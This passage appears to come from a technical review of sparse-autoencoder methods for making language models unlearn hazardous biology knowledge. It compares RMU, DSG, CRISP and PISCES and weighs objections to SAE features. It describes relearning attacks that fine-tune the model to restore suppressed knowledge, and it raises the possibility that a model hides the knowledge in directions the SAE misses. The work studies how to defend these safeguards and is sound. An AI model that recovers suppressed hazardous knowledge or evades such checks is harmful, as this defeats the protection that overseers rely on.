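Muhamed and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning models on the hazardous biology questions for ten epochs. RMU's protection quickly disappeared. Accuracy rose more slowly when DSG was applied only after fine-tuning. It stayed near chance for about seven epochs when DSG was also active during fine-tuning, but this lowered MMLU scores somewhat.

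This test favours DSG. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker can fine-tune the model through a developer's service but can't switch off the guardrail. RMU has no such protection, because its changes are in the weights that the attacker retrains. The attacker also trained on the questions used to measure recovery, so some of the increase could come from memorising answers rather than restoring suppressed knowledge.

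CRISP has no guardrail that someone could switch off, but Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether it resists deliberate attempts to extract the targeted knowledge.

### Objections to SAE features

The error term is a problem for any method that edits latents. In Li and Subramani's experiment, the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, depending on the layer. Ablating latents does not change the information in this error. Li and Subramani also kept the errors at their clean values throughout the model, so the errors in later layers could restore some of what an earlier ablation removed. Their experiment may therefore understate how much the latents matter.

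The clamping results show that an editor can keep the error term and still change the model's behaviour. The error is therefore more a reason to doubt that an edit is complete than to expect collateral damage. But the error can cause damage when a method rebuilds weights from latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit PISCES to selected neuron vectors because small reconstruction errors in too many vectors could add up and harm the model. CRISP uses the SAE only to measure latents during training, so it never inserts a reconstruction into the model. However, the model might learn to keep the knowledge in directions the SAE doesn't capture.

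Latents may also fail to match the features an engineer wants to edit. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature among several more specific latents. In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of what a general one represents. For example, a latent for animals might stay inactive on "dog" because the latent for dogs already encodes that a dog is an animal. Ablating the animal latent would then leave the model's representation of dogs as animals intact.

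To test whether dictionary size affects their results on reuse, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis for addition, colours and indirect objects with SAEs four times as wide. Reuse fell slightly for addition and stayed the same for the other two tasks, so splitting features further does not seem to change the result much. But the original dictionaries may already have split some features, and checking this would require a test with smaller ones.

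Some latents have the opposite problem and combine unrelated subjects. Ashuach and colleagues found that CRISP had selected one latent labelled as relating to flowers and another as relating to financial crises. The first also responded to text about viral replication, and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. Clamping these latents on every prompt could make the model worse at handling harmless text about flowers or finance. CRISP reduces this risk by suppressing latents only on the hazardous texts, but how well it protects other subjects depends on which texts the retain set contains.

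Another objection is that training an SAE again can produce a different dictionary. Li and Subramani cite work by Song and colleagues (2026) on this inconsistency and warn that it may confound results from feature circuits. If two dictionaries describe the same activations with different latents, neither set is clearly the model's own. This matters less for editing than for explanation, because an engineer needs only one dictionary that gives a precise edit. But success with one SAE doesn't guarantee that the method would work with another. Repeating the edit with an SAE trained from a different random start would test this.

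Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A successful edit should therefore be compared with edits along random directions before it counts as evidence for the learned features.

In a control of this kind, Farrell and colleagues used the chosen latents to decide when to intervene, but clamped other, randomly selected latents. In Gemma-2-2B, this made unlearning much less effective and increased the damage to ordinary text, which is evidence that the choice of directions matters. In the older Gemma-2B, random latents worked just as well. There, the SAE may have helped mainly by detecting hazardous text, after which almost any large disturbance would stop the model from answering correctly.

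Using neurons instead of features avoids training a dictionary. Li and Subramani cite a finding by Arora and colleagues (2026) that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of features. Li and Subramani's own feature circuits are ten times smaller than their neuron circuits, which seems to conflict with this finding, but their selection rule accounts for much of the difference. A fairer comparison would find the smallest circuit of each kind that has a given effect on a task.

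Marks and colleagues found small feature circuits but did not compare them with circuits made up only of MLP neurons, so their result does not contradict the claim either.

Neurons also have no error term and do not depend on which SAE is used. Li and Subramani would have had to train 108 SAEs to extend their feature analysis to the other four models, whereas using neurons required no extra training. But a person could not easily inspect a list of neurons the way a person inspects features in SHIFT.

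Neurons and latents have similar specificity gaps, so neurons are a natural baseline for feature edits. The unlearning experiments mainly compare SAE methods with fine-tuning and fact editing. To compare them with neuron edits, an engineer could choose neurons by the same contrast between hazardous and harmless text, clamp them under the same conditions, and adjust the strength until both edits cause equal forgetting. Any remaining difference in damage would show the effect of using learned features rather than neurons.
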